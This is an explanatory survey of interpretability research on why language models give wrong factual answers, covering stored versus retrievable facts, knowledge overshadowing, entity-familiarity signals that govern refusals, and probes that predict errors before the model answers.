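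| Method | Errors in which the right answer was readable |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 23–42% |
| Logit lens with a fitted correction for each layer | 33–43% |
| Trained probe | 27–31% |
| Control probe, trained on randomly chosen "right" answers | 10–15% |

An answer unrelated to the subject would rank first among nine candidates about 11% of the time, which is close to the control probe's rate. The real probe exceeded the control by 14 to 21 percentage points in every model. Some of that margin could come from learning which answers are common for a relation, since a control trained on random labels can't learn that. All three methods agreed on only 10–16% of the errors. These models therefore encode the right answer in some cases where they give a wrong one, but not in most, as far as these methods can detect.

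Ruscio and Thompson next looked at how far the right answer was from winning. A token's final score is

z = π × ‖w‖

where w is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, ‖w‖ is its length, and π is how far the model's final vector extends in that direction. For each error, they raised π for the right token to its median value in the model's successful answers. The right token then came first in 83–92% of the errors, compared with less than 1% after a random change of the same size. In a second family of models, the same edit worked for 47% of errors at 0.6 billion parameters and 85% at 14 billion.

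This high success rate is not evidence that the models had stored the facts, because the researchers had to know the right answer to make the edit, and the same method could presumably push many wrong answers to the top. Among errors where the right token trailed by a similar amount, the edit also recovered the right answer 7 to 16 percentage points less often when that answer was readable. An answer can therefore be detectable halfway through the network and still rank far from the top in the final output.

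The rest of each answer is more informative. The edit supplied the right first token in most cases, but the full answer was correct for only 30–38% of the errors. Some first tokens fit several names, so a model that has produced "Bob" may continue with "Bob Dylan" when the answer is Bobby Paterson. Still, the beginning of a name is a strong hint, but it usually wasn't enough. This suggests that most of the errors concerned facts that these small models hadn't stored in a usable form.

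Changing the prompt can reveal facts that a model has stored but failed to recall. For each of the eight models, Ruscio and Thompson found 18 to 45 cases in which the model answered a question correctly under one format or instruction and incorrectly under another. They copied the residual vector from the successful prompt into the failing one three-quarters of the way through the network. This recovered the right first token in 56–89% of cases, but in no more than 12% when the vector came from a different question.

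Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) studied the same phenomenon in the chat version of Llama-2 in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*. When they asked the model to complete "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of", it answered mathematics. When they asked for his professional field as a question, it replied that this was not clear from the biographical information. They used the logit lens to follow the right answer through the layers. The right answer ranked first at some layer in about 78% of successful prompts, compared with 31% of failed ones. Usually, then, the failed prompt didn't trigger the lookup properly. In a minority of failures, the right answer ranked first but later layers suppressed it.

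### Nearly everything stored, much of it out of reach

These studies needed access to the models' activations. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from retrieval using only the models' answers, so they could test commercial systems. They took 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages and asked 13 models ten questions about each fact. They asked each question eight times, with and without thinking, which is intermediate text the model writes before it answers.

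To test whether a model had encoded (stored) a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia text up to the answer. The text about the band Love and Money gives the group's city, year of formation and other three members, and stops at "along with bassist". The model either completed the sentence or answered a direct question placed after the same text. A fact counted as encoded if more than half of the gradable attempts at either task were right. The researchers turned thinking off for this test so that the model could not work out the answer.

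The test for knowing a fact was much stricter. The model had to answer four questions without the passage, each correctly more than half the time. Two asked for the bassist who founded the band with three members of Friends Again, and two asked for the band that Paterson and those three had founded. The table shows the results for six of the models. It leaves out a few facts, at most 1%, that a model failed to complete from the passage but answered correctly after thinking.

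| Model | Not encoded | Encoded, recalled directly | Encoded, recalled only with thinking | Encoded, not recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2% | 72% | 15% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 4% | 62% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 18% | 18% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 23% | 36% | 9% | 32% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 57% | 10% | 4% | 29% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | 85% | 1% | 1% | 13% |

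Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, yet they failed to recall 26–34% directly and 11–12% even with thinking. The newer GPT-5.2 did somewhat worse on both counts. Larger Gemma models had encoded far more facts than smaller ones, but the share of facts they had encoded but couldn't recall was also higher.

There are good reasons to expect near-complete encoding on this test. Developers probably give Wikipedia high priority in training, and the researchers chose facts that models were likely to have encountered. The passage is also a strong cue, since it reproduces the words that came before the answer in training. A model might sometimes guess the answer from the passage, although the researchers tried to remove guessable facts. The smallest Gemma model passed the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so simple guessing can't explain a score of 98%, but a larger model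 may guess better. Encoding also remained nearly complete under a far stricter threshold, which required essentially all attempts at a task to be right.

The 26–34% figure exaggerates how often a user would get a wrong answer, because a fact counts as not recalled if the model fails even one of the four questions about it. GPT-5 correctly answered both questions in the original direction for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%.

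Reverse questions were harder for 12 of the 13 models, as we would expect from the one-way lookup from name to attribute. But when the models had four options to choose from, they did about as well on reverse questions as on direct ones, and nine did better on the reverse ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have stored the association in both directions and only fail to retrieve it in one. A simpler explanation is that the one-way lookup is enough, because if "Love and Money" is among the options, the model can look up that band's bassist and match him to the name in the question.

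Wording made no significant difference in any of the study's 104 comparisons. This can be compatible with the cases where a change of prompt let a model recall a fact it had missed, because the study compared success rates over the whole set of facts. If a new wording helps with some facts and hurts with a similar number of others, the average stays about the same. The study's models were also mostly newer and stronger than those in the earlier studies.

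Popularity affected recall much more than encoding. The researchers compared the fifth of facts from the least-viewed Wikipedia pages with the fifth from the most-viewed. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the less popular facts and 99.5% of the more popular ones. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63% of the less popular ones and 85% of the more popular ones. So for the strongest models, lower accuracy on less popular Wikipedia subjects is mainly a retrieval problem. Jiang and colleagues had found only a weak link between popularity and failures to recall known facts, but they tested a much smaller model.

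### Why thinking helps with a simple fact

Among the facts that the thinking-trained models had encoded but failed to recall directly, thinking recovered 40–65%, even though recalling a fact such as a bassist's name doesn't require several steps. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 percentage points on the less popular facts and 11 on the more popular ones, and GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones.

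Calderon and colleagues considered three explanations:

- Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that one of the eight attempts is more likely to be right by chance.
- The model might infer the answer from other facts. For example, it might work out that a Manchester band of the 1990s probably first played at a well-known Manchester club.
- Writing down related facts might bring back the stored one, much as the Wikipedia passage does.

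Variety can't be the main reason thinking helped the models trained to do it. More random answers would have made them less consistent, but thinking also raised the number of questions they answered correctly almost every time. Most of the Gemma models, which had no such training and thought only because the prompt told them to, did become less consistent. They gave at least one right answer to more questions but were consistently right on fewer.

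Inference is harder to rule out. In the models trained to think, thinking recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so most of the benefit depends on having stored the fact. But a model that has not stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The researchers favour the third explanation, arguing that simple facts like these don't require a chain of reasoning. One more direct test would be to remove the related facts from the intermediate text and check whether the model still gives the answer.

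### When a stronger association wins

A model can also retrieve a fact that answers a different question. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that names Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The model associates the country with its leader so strongly that the word "singer" has too little effect on its answer.

To study this overshadowing under controlled conditions, they trained models from scratch on sequences of random tokens. Many sequences led to answer A, and fewer led to answer B. The two kinds differed only in a short part that determined the answer. The researchers then gave the models prompts for which B was correct and counted how often the models answered A.

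The error rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the ratio between the two kinds of sequence, which ranged from 2:1 to 100:1. It also rose linearly with the logarithm of the model's size and of the prompt's length relative to the part that determined the answer. A model could therefore still replace a fact that appears in many documents with a similar one that appears in a hundred times as many.

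The effect of model size is surprising, since larger models usually recall more. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) offer a possible explanation in *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*. They trained models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar sequences and tested them throughout training. Overshadowing rose to nearly 100% early on and later receded. At first, most of the training loss came from the common pattern, so the models learned that first. The exceptions then accounted for a growing share of the loss, and the models began to learn them too. Larger models started overshadowing earlier and recovered sooner, so they could look better or worse than small ones depending on when they were compared. Zhang and colleagues trained their models until they stopped improving, however, so timing may not explain the whole disagreement. A larger dataset slowed the recovery, so models trained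 on web-scale data may also be slow to recover rare facts.

Competition also affects current commercial models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote 2,925 questions that each describe a scientist and offer two names. Most of the description fits both people, but a decisive fact rules one of them out. For example, a physicist who taught at a university and did *not* formulate special relativity could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The researchers asked separately about the decisive fact for each candidate, to check whether the model could recall it.

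Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. (Gemini had helped write the questions, which may have lowered its error rate.) When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, no model got more than 3.4% wrong, and six of the eight configurations made no mistakes. So the models could handle the comparison and the word "not", but had trouble when they also had to recall the facts.

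The models could often recall those facts when asked about them separately. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking answered both separate questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those items. Across the eight configurations, 36% to 80% of the errors were on items where the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% were on items where it had answered both incorrectly.

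Thinking helped some models much more than others. Claude's error rate fell from 24% to 6% and DeepSeek's from 37% to 11%, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 12% to 10%, and Gemini's rose from 2.5% to 3.2%. These errors were wrong multiple-choice answers, not invented names, so they show only that a model can have the facts and still fail to use them.

Every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two scientists, so the models weren't simply picking the more famous one. A general preference for common words doesn't explain much either. Ruscio and Thompson found that a model's average final vector favoured the wrong token over the right one in 67–82% of errors, and that this built-in preference was related to how common the tokens were. But when they removed the direction associated with word frequency, the right token came first in at most 5.4% of the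 errors. The associations that matter seem to be more specific, such as the one between a particular person and a particular prize.

In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for these specific associations in the scientist questions. They replaced the vectors of one keyword at a time, such as the name of an award, with an average vector and measured how the model's preference between the two candidates changed. Replacing a single keyword often changed the preference a lot, but about as much when the model had answered correctly as when it had not. Pairs of keywords pushed the model toward opposite candidates somewhat more often when it had answered incorrectly (19% of pairs) than when it had answered correctly (14%).

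They also tested whether training frequency can cause such a preference. They invented 50 pairs of people who shared four facts and continued training three models on text about them, varying how much more often one of the shared facts appeared with one person than with the other. As this gap grew, the models more strongly favoured the person who had appeared with the fact more often, even though it was true of both. The effect was about nine times as large in Ministral-3 as in Llama-3.2. This is direct evidence that frequency causes the bias, although they trained only the last four blocks of each network and the people were fictional.

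### For which facts is "missing" the right word?

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they tested models of very different sizes. Calderon and colleagues' results imply that the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters had encoded 14% of the facts it failed to recall directly. The share rises to 36% at 4 billion, 53% at 12 billion and 63% at 27 billion, and it is about 88% for GPT-5 and 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Ruscio and Thompson's models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the right answer was readable in 23–43% of the models' errors, which is in line with the smaller Gemma models. The match may be partly coincidental, since the studies used different facts and criteria.

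The criteria matter because a model can store a fact more or less strongly. If the made-up amphitheatre were in Italy and the model had read about it a few times, the name might add 0.2 points to Italy's score. That would cut France's lead from 0.3 points to 0.1, and a user would still see a wrong answer. A probe might well detect the extra 0.2 points, and a Wikipedia passage mentioning a Roman emperor might add another point and put Italy first. Whether the model counts as having stored the fact then depends on how much help the test provides.

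A correct answer under any of these conditions is good evidence that the model has stored relevant information, provided the answer is hard to guess. Failure under all of them is weaker evidence that the information is missing, because another cue might have worked.

The rarity of the facts matters even more. "Rare" in Calderon and colleagues' test means a fact comes from one of the less-viewed Wikipedia pages in the sample. Each fact also had to pass a series of checks against Google Search, so most probably appear on several websites. Most people have no Wikipedia page. The 94.5% encoding rate for less popular facts is therefore weak evidence about whether a model encodes facts about someone who appears in three documents.

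A fact is missing if it never appeared in the training data. *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) describes models trained on a database of facts, so the researchers knew exactly what each model had seen. No model got its error rate below 50% on facts outside its training data, and the correct answers must have come from patterns in the training data. Even for facts in the training data, a model needed 20 or more passes through all of it to come close to the lowest error rate possible for its size.

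That last result suggests that many facts in the training text are missing from the models trained on it. Developers don't usually repeat all their web data 20 times, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models learned next to nothing about people who appeared about once. A small model has probably stored little or nothing of a fact found in a single document. Frontier models may retain more from seeing a fact once, but outsiders can't check this without access to the training data.

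Seldom-stated facts about famous subjects, such as the page numbers of a well-known paper, are probably also missing from the model. The model can't retrieve the obscure chess player's date of birth, however the question is worded or however long the model thinks, because none of the training documents gives it.

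## How does a model recognise a name, and why does it sometimes answer anyway?

When a model lacks a fact, the best reply is "I don't know". To give that reply only when appropriate, the model needs an internal signal that distinguishes subjects it can recall a lot about, such as Kasparov, from those it can't, such as an obscure chess player. Researchers have found such signals in several families of models. In at least one commercial chat model, a familiar name suppresses a default tendency to decline, so the model may answer because it recognises the name, even if it lacks the fact. Researchers disagree about how much a model's ordinary refusals depend on these signals.

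### Latents for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs of recognition in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the models fill in facts about them, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They labelled a subject known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore describe what the model could recall, not how often the subject appeared in its training data. The researchers acknowledge that some labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess correctly or know only facts that they didn't test.

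They then used sparse autoencoders to split the vector at the last token of each name into latents. For each latent, they calculated the share of known names on which it was active, f(known), and the share of unknown names, f(unknown). The difference is its separation score:

s(known) = f(known) − f(unknown)

s(unknown) = f(unknown) − f(known)

For example, a latent that is active on 80% of known names and 5% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.75. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off.

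A latent could score high on players and still be useless for songs, so the researchers took each latent's lowest score across the four types of subject and chose the latent whose lowest score was highest. The resulting known-entity latent is active on Michael Jordan, LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The unknown-entity latent is active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan", the made-up player Wilson Brown and the made-up song "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the latents on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. Unknown-entity latents were active on these more often, and known-entity latents less often.

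The separation is useful but imperfect. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested the two latents on 800 subjects that had not been used to choose them. The AUC was 0.87 for the known-entity latent and 0.75 for the unknown-entity latent.

### How a network could recognise a pair of words

These latents show that a model has a recognition signal, but not how the model computes it. The blog post *Localising recognition* proposes a mechanism for two-word phrases in GPT-2 Small, an early 12-layer model. Its author compared five familiar phrases, such as "George Bush" and "hot dog", with five unfamiliar ones, such as "Shark car" and "Hot cat". One neuron in the first layer was active on all the familiar phrases and almost inactive on the unfamiliar ones.

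Much of the difference came from one attention head. When "Bush" follows "George", the head attends almost entirely to "George". When the two words don't belong together, its attention spreads over about five nearby tokens. Words that often begin a phrase raise the neuron's activity and filler words such as "the" lower it, so the neuron activates when the head focuses on a matching first word but not when its attention is scattered.

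To test this account, the author used the weights to list phrases that the model should recognise. The list included United Airlines, Tim Cook and the Chicago Tribune, none of which was among the ten examples. It also included "Pope Anna" and "electrical flowers". The author had expected some accidental matches. Most pairs of words never occur together in text, so nothing in training would correct a match between them.

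This may be one way a model comes to treat a made-up name as familiar. But the mechanism detects common phrases, which is easier than detecting whether the model can recall facts about someone. Nobody has shown that larger models compute their known-entity latents this way.

### Raising the latents changes refusals and attention

Ferrando and colleagues found their latents in the base model, but base models rarely decline to answer, so they tested the effect on refusals in the chat version. They added a latent's direction to the residual stream at the last token of the name and at the tokens that end the user's instruction. When they raised the unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B declined nearly all of the 100 questions for each type of unknown subject. It also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity latent made refusals slightly less common. In one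 example, the model declined a question about Wilson Brown without the intervention but invented an answer with it.

They also removed the unknown-entity direction by altering the weights so that no component could write along it. The model then declined to answer much less often. This is better evidence than steering alone that the model relies on the direction. Directions from the base model work in the chat model, which suggests that post-training connected refusals to an existing signal. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

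Recognition also affects the lookup. The heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. They attended less to a name, even a known one, when the researchers raised the unknown-entity latent, and more when they raised the known-entity latent. A head calculates its attention to a position partly from the vector there, so adding a direction at the name can change how much information the head takes from that position.

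In the made-up Colosseum example, less attention to the name would shrink the scores in the rows that separate Italy from other countries. More attention to an unknown name can't supply a fact the model never stored, but it could bring in misleading associations.

When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, the chat model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects. Raising the latents shifted this answer only slightly. So a model can have a fairly good internal signal of recognition and still be unreliable when asked whether it knows a subject.

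### A refusal that is on by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the same behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their employer, Anthropic. They trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers, and this replacement is made up of 30 million features. As with latents, few features are active at once and many have a recognisable meaning. The researchers used the replacement to draw attribution graphs, which are diagrams showing estimates of how strongly each feature raised or lowered others for a particular prompt. They then checked the graphs by changing the features in the original model.

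The researchers tested the model with a made-up name, Michael Batkin. When they had it continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", as a base model would, it wrote "pickleball", but when they asked it the question as a chatbot, it apologised and said it could find no definite record of him.

According to the graph, a group of "can't answer" features produced the apology. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model leans towards declining by default. Features that represent unfamiliar names strengthened the group further. Features related to sport pushed the model to name a sport, but their effect was weaker.

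The name "Michael Jordan" activates features related to him, which activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". In this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing has suppressed the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, so it doesn't need to detect its own ignorance.

The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers raised the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features in the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

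The graph had led the researchers to expect that raising the unfamiliar-name features would make the model decline the Jordan question, but this was not enough. They also had to change the features by much more than their normal activity to get interesting effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they published the successes. The graphs also copy each head's attention pattern from the original model without explaining it, so they can't show whether recognition changes attention in Claude as it does in Gemma.

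### The Karpathy case

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, a member of their group. It replied that it could not confidently name one. The "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features were active, and the known-answer features were not. When the researchers increased the activity of the known-answer features, the model made up a paper.

The researchers then asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known deep learning researcher. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Several of the known-entity and known-answer features from the Jordan question were active, but more weakly. When the researchers strongly suppressed them, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually declined. Karpathy's name seems to have lifted the default refusal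 even though the model did not name a paper he wrote.

Once the model had started to answer, the famous paper was a plausible guess. Similarly, *Popular but Wrong* (2025) suggests that a model that hasn't learned who directed a film may name a more famous director.

The model might have stored the titles of Karpathy's papers, several of which are widely cited, and failed to retrieve them, so the example doesn't show that it knew nothing about them. Either way, the signal that let it answer was mainly about Karpathy, not about whether it could name one of his papers. Features labelled "known answer" can apparently respond when the model knows a lot about the subject but cannot give the answer.

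### Do models invent most about half-familiar subjects?

If familiarity with a name suppresses refusals, a model should invent the most about subjects whose names appeared in its training data often enough to seem familiar, but whose details, such as birth dates or publications, appeared too rarely for it to learn. It declines questions about names it doesn't recognise, and usually recalls the facts about famous ones. The numbers below are made up to show the effect.

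| Subject | Chance that the name suppresses refusal | Chance of recalling the fact | Declines | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost unknown | 5% | 2% | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Half-familiar | 70% | 30% | 30% | 21% | 49% |
| Famous | 99% | 90% | 1% | 89% | 10% |

This pattern can occur only in a model that declines questions about unfamiliar names. A model that always answers would be wrong most often about the least familiar subjects, as in the experiments on training frequency. Ferrando and colleagues discarded the subjects for which the model got only one attribute right, so their experiments can't test the prediction.

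Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The test had 784 questions about science, history, culture and cinema. The model was wrong on about 38% of questions about well-known older facts, 67% of those about obscure older facts, and 50% of those about events after its training data ended. It declined to answer 147 questions, all about those later events. One of the obscure questions was who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. The model confidently named the wrong actor, although the award is famous and the answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in its training data.

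The pattern fits the prediction, but the model's refusals may have had little to do with unfamiliar names. Nearly all the questions about later events contained a year, and Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals. Many of those questions were also written to provoke refusals, so the model's error rate on them depends partly on how Kazei chose them.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma-4-12B on Polish people and cities, using made-up names and real ones from across the range of Wikipedia page views. The model declined to answer in 44% of its responses about real subjects and 62% of those about made-up ones. When it answered about a real subject, it was wrong roughly 90% of the time. Roughly half of all its responses about real subjects were therefore wrong, compared with at most 38% of those about made-up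 ones.

That supports the prediction, but the results for a smaller set of athletes in the same study fit it less well. The model declined questions about 24% of famous athletes, 81% of real but obscure ones and 64% of made-up ones. If it recognised the obscure athletes, it should have declined questions about them less often than about the made-up ones. There were only 42 athletes in each group, so the difference between 81% and 64% may be due to chance. The famous athletes it declined to answer questions about were mostly those whose names produced weaker signs of familiarity in its activations, which fits a version of the account in which recognition is a matter of degree.

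Training a model to decline also seems to work less well for familiar subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that a model trained to decline when it knew little about the subject did so in only 28% of the cases where it made errors based on associations with a familiar subject. Hu and colleagues found fewer errors in all eight configurations when at least one of the two scientists was in the top 1% by fame. Their multiple-choice questions had no option to decline, so they test recall and not whether fame suppresses refusals.

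Models also sometimes treat made-up names as real. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of made-up names. In a test by Bang and colleagues, Llama-3.1-405B accepted about 11% of nonsensical names as real. One possible cause comes from *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025), which found that models became less likely to decline questions about unknown people when training data strongly linked names to attributes. A Polish-looking surname might therefore be enough to make a model state an unknown person's nationality.

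These results make the prediction plausible, but none of the experiments tests it directly. A good test would use a chat model with public training data, count how often each name and each fact appears in that data, and measure refusals and recall separately for subjects ranging from rare to common.

### Does the model normally use these signals?

Ferrando and colleagues steered the model with a vector about twice as long as the residual vector, far beyond what the model normally produces. Che and Li therefore tested whether the same latents affect refusals at the values they take on ordinary questions.

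They first repeated the strong steering on 400 questions about unknown subjects, and refusals rose from 33% to 79%. They then changed the unknown-entity latent only at the last token of the name. Setting it to a high but natural value, near the 95th percentile, raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. Setting it to the value that the published steering reaches raised refusals by 12 points.

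The researchers also tested 148 pairs of questions, each with one question about a known subject and one about an unknown subject. The model declined to answer the questions about unknown subjects 28 percentage points more often. Copying the unknown-entity latent's value from the unknown subject to the known one reproduced only 12% of that difference, and copying it the other way removed only 7%. Neither figure differs reliably from zero.

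The vector at a name carries information the model needs to answer accurately, but a test with alternative names shows that the known-entity latent holds little of it. The model was more accurate about a video game when the question called it *Battlefield Play4Free* than when it used the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole vector from the common name into the question with the rare name recovered nearly all of this gain, but copying only the latent's value recovered none.

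A single latent may be too narrow. Che and Li also used the difference between the average vectors for known and unknown names, which can combine the contributions of many latents. The results for the share of the difference in refusals are below.

| Model | Reproduced by copying the value for an unknown name | Removed by copying the value for a known name |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |
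| Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |

In Llama, this direction is nearly enough to produce the refusals, but other components seem to compensate when researchers remove it at the name. In Gemma, removing it has a larger effect than adding it. Recognition therefore influences refusals in both models, though the published latents account for little of that influence.

This does not contradict the earlier result that refusals fell when Ferrando and colleagues removed the unknown-entity direction from all the weights, because Che and Li changed it at only one layer and one token. They showed how much scope matters using a separate direction for refusing instructions. Removing that direction at a single place cut refusals by about 5 points, while removing it everywhere cut them by 45.

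Other replications have also found it easier to detect recognition than to use it to control refusals. Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a latent in the middle of Qwen3.6-27B that separated known from unknown subjects with an AUC of 0.81, but steering with it had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 latents at once raised wrong answers about known subjects from 62% to 77% and reduced right ones from 8% to zero.

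In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated questions about real subjects from questions about fake ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. When the researchers added the average difference in activations between the two groups to the residual stream, the model declined less often and invented more. They attribute this to a mechanism that copies the prominent name into the answer and overwhelms the signal that the name is fake. Amplifying their latent for unrecognised names up to fifty times did not change the number of refusals, though this was not the latent that Ferrando and colleagues had used.

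Brzezinka's work on Gemma-4-12B shows the clearest control over refusals. It used the average difference in activations between famous athletes and obscure or made-up ones as a direction. Pushing the activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards "familiar" cut refusals about obscure and made-up athletes from 73% to zero, and the model fluently invented biographies for them. The second push was about 13% as long as the residual vector, far smaller than in the original Gemma 2 experiment. Random directions of the same length never caused a refusal and often produced gibberish.

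But Brzezinka added the direction at every token, including those the model generated in its answer, so the experiment does not isolate what happens when the model first reads the name. Brzezinka also used the same 42 athletes per group to find the direction and to test it. Ardoin, Cai and Wunder also report, in *Where Confabulation Lives*, that directions linked to invention about unknown subjects can change a model's behaviour. Together, these experiments show that familiarity can control refusals, but how much it normally does so is uncertain and probably differs from model to model.

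### Models that recognise a name but never decline

Some models' activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the models make almost no use of this when answering. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish family of models, on famous, obscure and made-up Polish names. Simple statistics of the activations at the end of the question separated famous from made-up names with an AUC of at least 0.95 at every size. Yet when asked about athletes, the models declined to answer in only two of 2,520 responses.

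The same study shows that a model can recognise a name while knowing little about the person. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did not give consistently and fully correct answers about any of the 42 famous athletes. The largest, with 11 billion, did so for 19. The grading was strict and counted some answers as wrong because they were cut off. A small model can thus register that the footballer Robert Lewandowski is famous and still invent a championship for him. In Brzezinka's other study, the largest Bielik and the largest models tested from the Qwen3 and PLLuM families each gave 1,600 answers without once declining.

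Whether a chat model acts on the signal probably depends largely on post-training. The developers of Gemma 2 included training examples that encourage the model to decline when it might otherwise invent something. According to Kazei, the developers of Llama 3 tested what their model knew and generated refusals for questions it confidently got wrong. Such training can also teach rules largely unrelated to recognition. Gemma-4-12B declined 52–64% of the time when asked about real people but only 3% when asked about cities, which looks like special caution about biographies.

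Two models with similar knowledge can therefore differ greatly in how much they invent. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described about 39% of the subjects correctly. Llama declined 31% and invented descriptions for 30%, while Gemma declined fewer than 3% and invented descriptions for 59%. Declining more often has a drawback too, since GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 left about half the questions unanswered. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) found a similar split when it asked a range of models about people. Overall, refusals were most common for the least recognised groups, but some models always produced a confident biography.

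A model steered to start declining may still invent an answer. Kazei steered Qwen3-1.7B so that it began its replies with the words it normally uses to decline. Only about a third of those replies ended as refusals, and most of the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with those words, without changing its activations, produced refusals just as often. Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but didn't change the answers that had been correct. In this small model, the steering direction seems to control how a reply begins without changing which facts the model has stored.

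## Can a wrong answer be predicted before the model starts to write it?

Researchers can often predict a wrong answer before the model starts to write it, but not reliably. The model processes the whole question before it writes the first word of its answer, and probes trained on the resulting activations predict wrong answers, mostly with an AUC between 0.65 and 0.85. With such a warning, a chatbot could search the web or decline to answer before it writes anything. But some questions look hard from their wording alone, and in some models a probe hardly does better than a classifier given only the question's text.

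### Three positions to read

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "In what year was Garry Kasparov born?" A probe could read the model's activations at any of three positions:

- **The last token of the name.** The vector here can depend on the name and the words before it, but not on "born", which comes later. It can contain whatever subject enrichment has added about Kasparov.
- **The end of the question.** By the question mark, attention heads can combine the name with the requested attribute. The vector can therefore reflect whether the model has stored this particular fact.
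- **The position just before the answer.** Chat programs add a few tokens after the question to mark the start of the model's turn. At the last of these, the final layer's vector determines the probabilities for the first word of the reply, so it can also reflect how closely the possible answers compete.

If the prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "Garry Kasparov was born in", its end is also the position just before the answer.

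### Estimating knowledge from the name alone

Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tested how much a probe can predict from a name. Their probe, KEEN, reads the last token of the name in a neutral sentence such as "This document describes Napoleon", so it has no information about what anyone will ask. It averages the vectors from three neighbouring layers, about three-quarters of the way through the network, into one vector z and calculates

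score = σ(θ · z)

where σ keeps the score between 0 and 1, and training sets the weights θ. The researchers trained one version to predict the share of questions about a subject that the model answers correctly, using 3,472 subjects from PopQA with about five questions each. They trained another to predict the share of claims in a model-written biography that Wikipedia supports.

On subjects held back from its training, KEEN's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.58–0.68 in six models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters. For biographies, tested in two models, the correlations were 0.66 and 0.77. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25–0.32.

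The comparison with page views is somewhat unfair because the researchers used raw view counts, and a few very famous subjects can distort such a correlation, as in the made-up catalogue of medical codes. On a logarithmic scale, page views did almost as well as KEEN on the biographies written by one model, Vicuna-13B (0.65 against 0.66), but KEEN still did better in the other tests.

Further training can change a subject's KEEN score, but not its page views. When Gottesman and Geva trained Llama-2-7B further on Wikipedia paragraphs about one subject at a time, the model's accuracy on that subject rose by 16 percentage points on average, and the KEEN score rose by 0.18.

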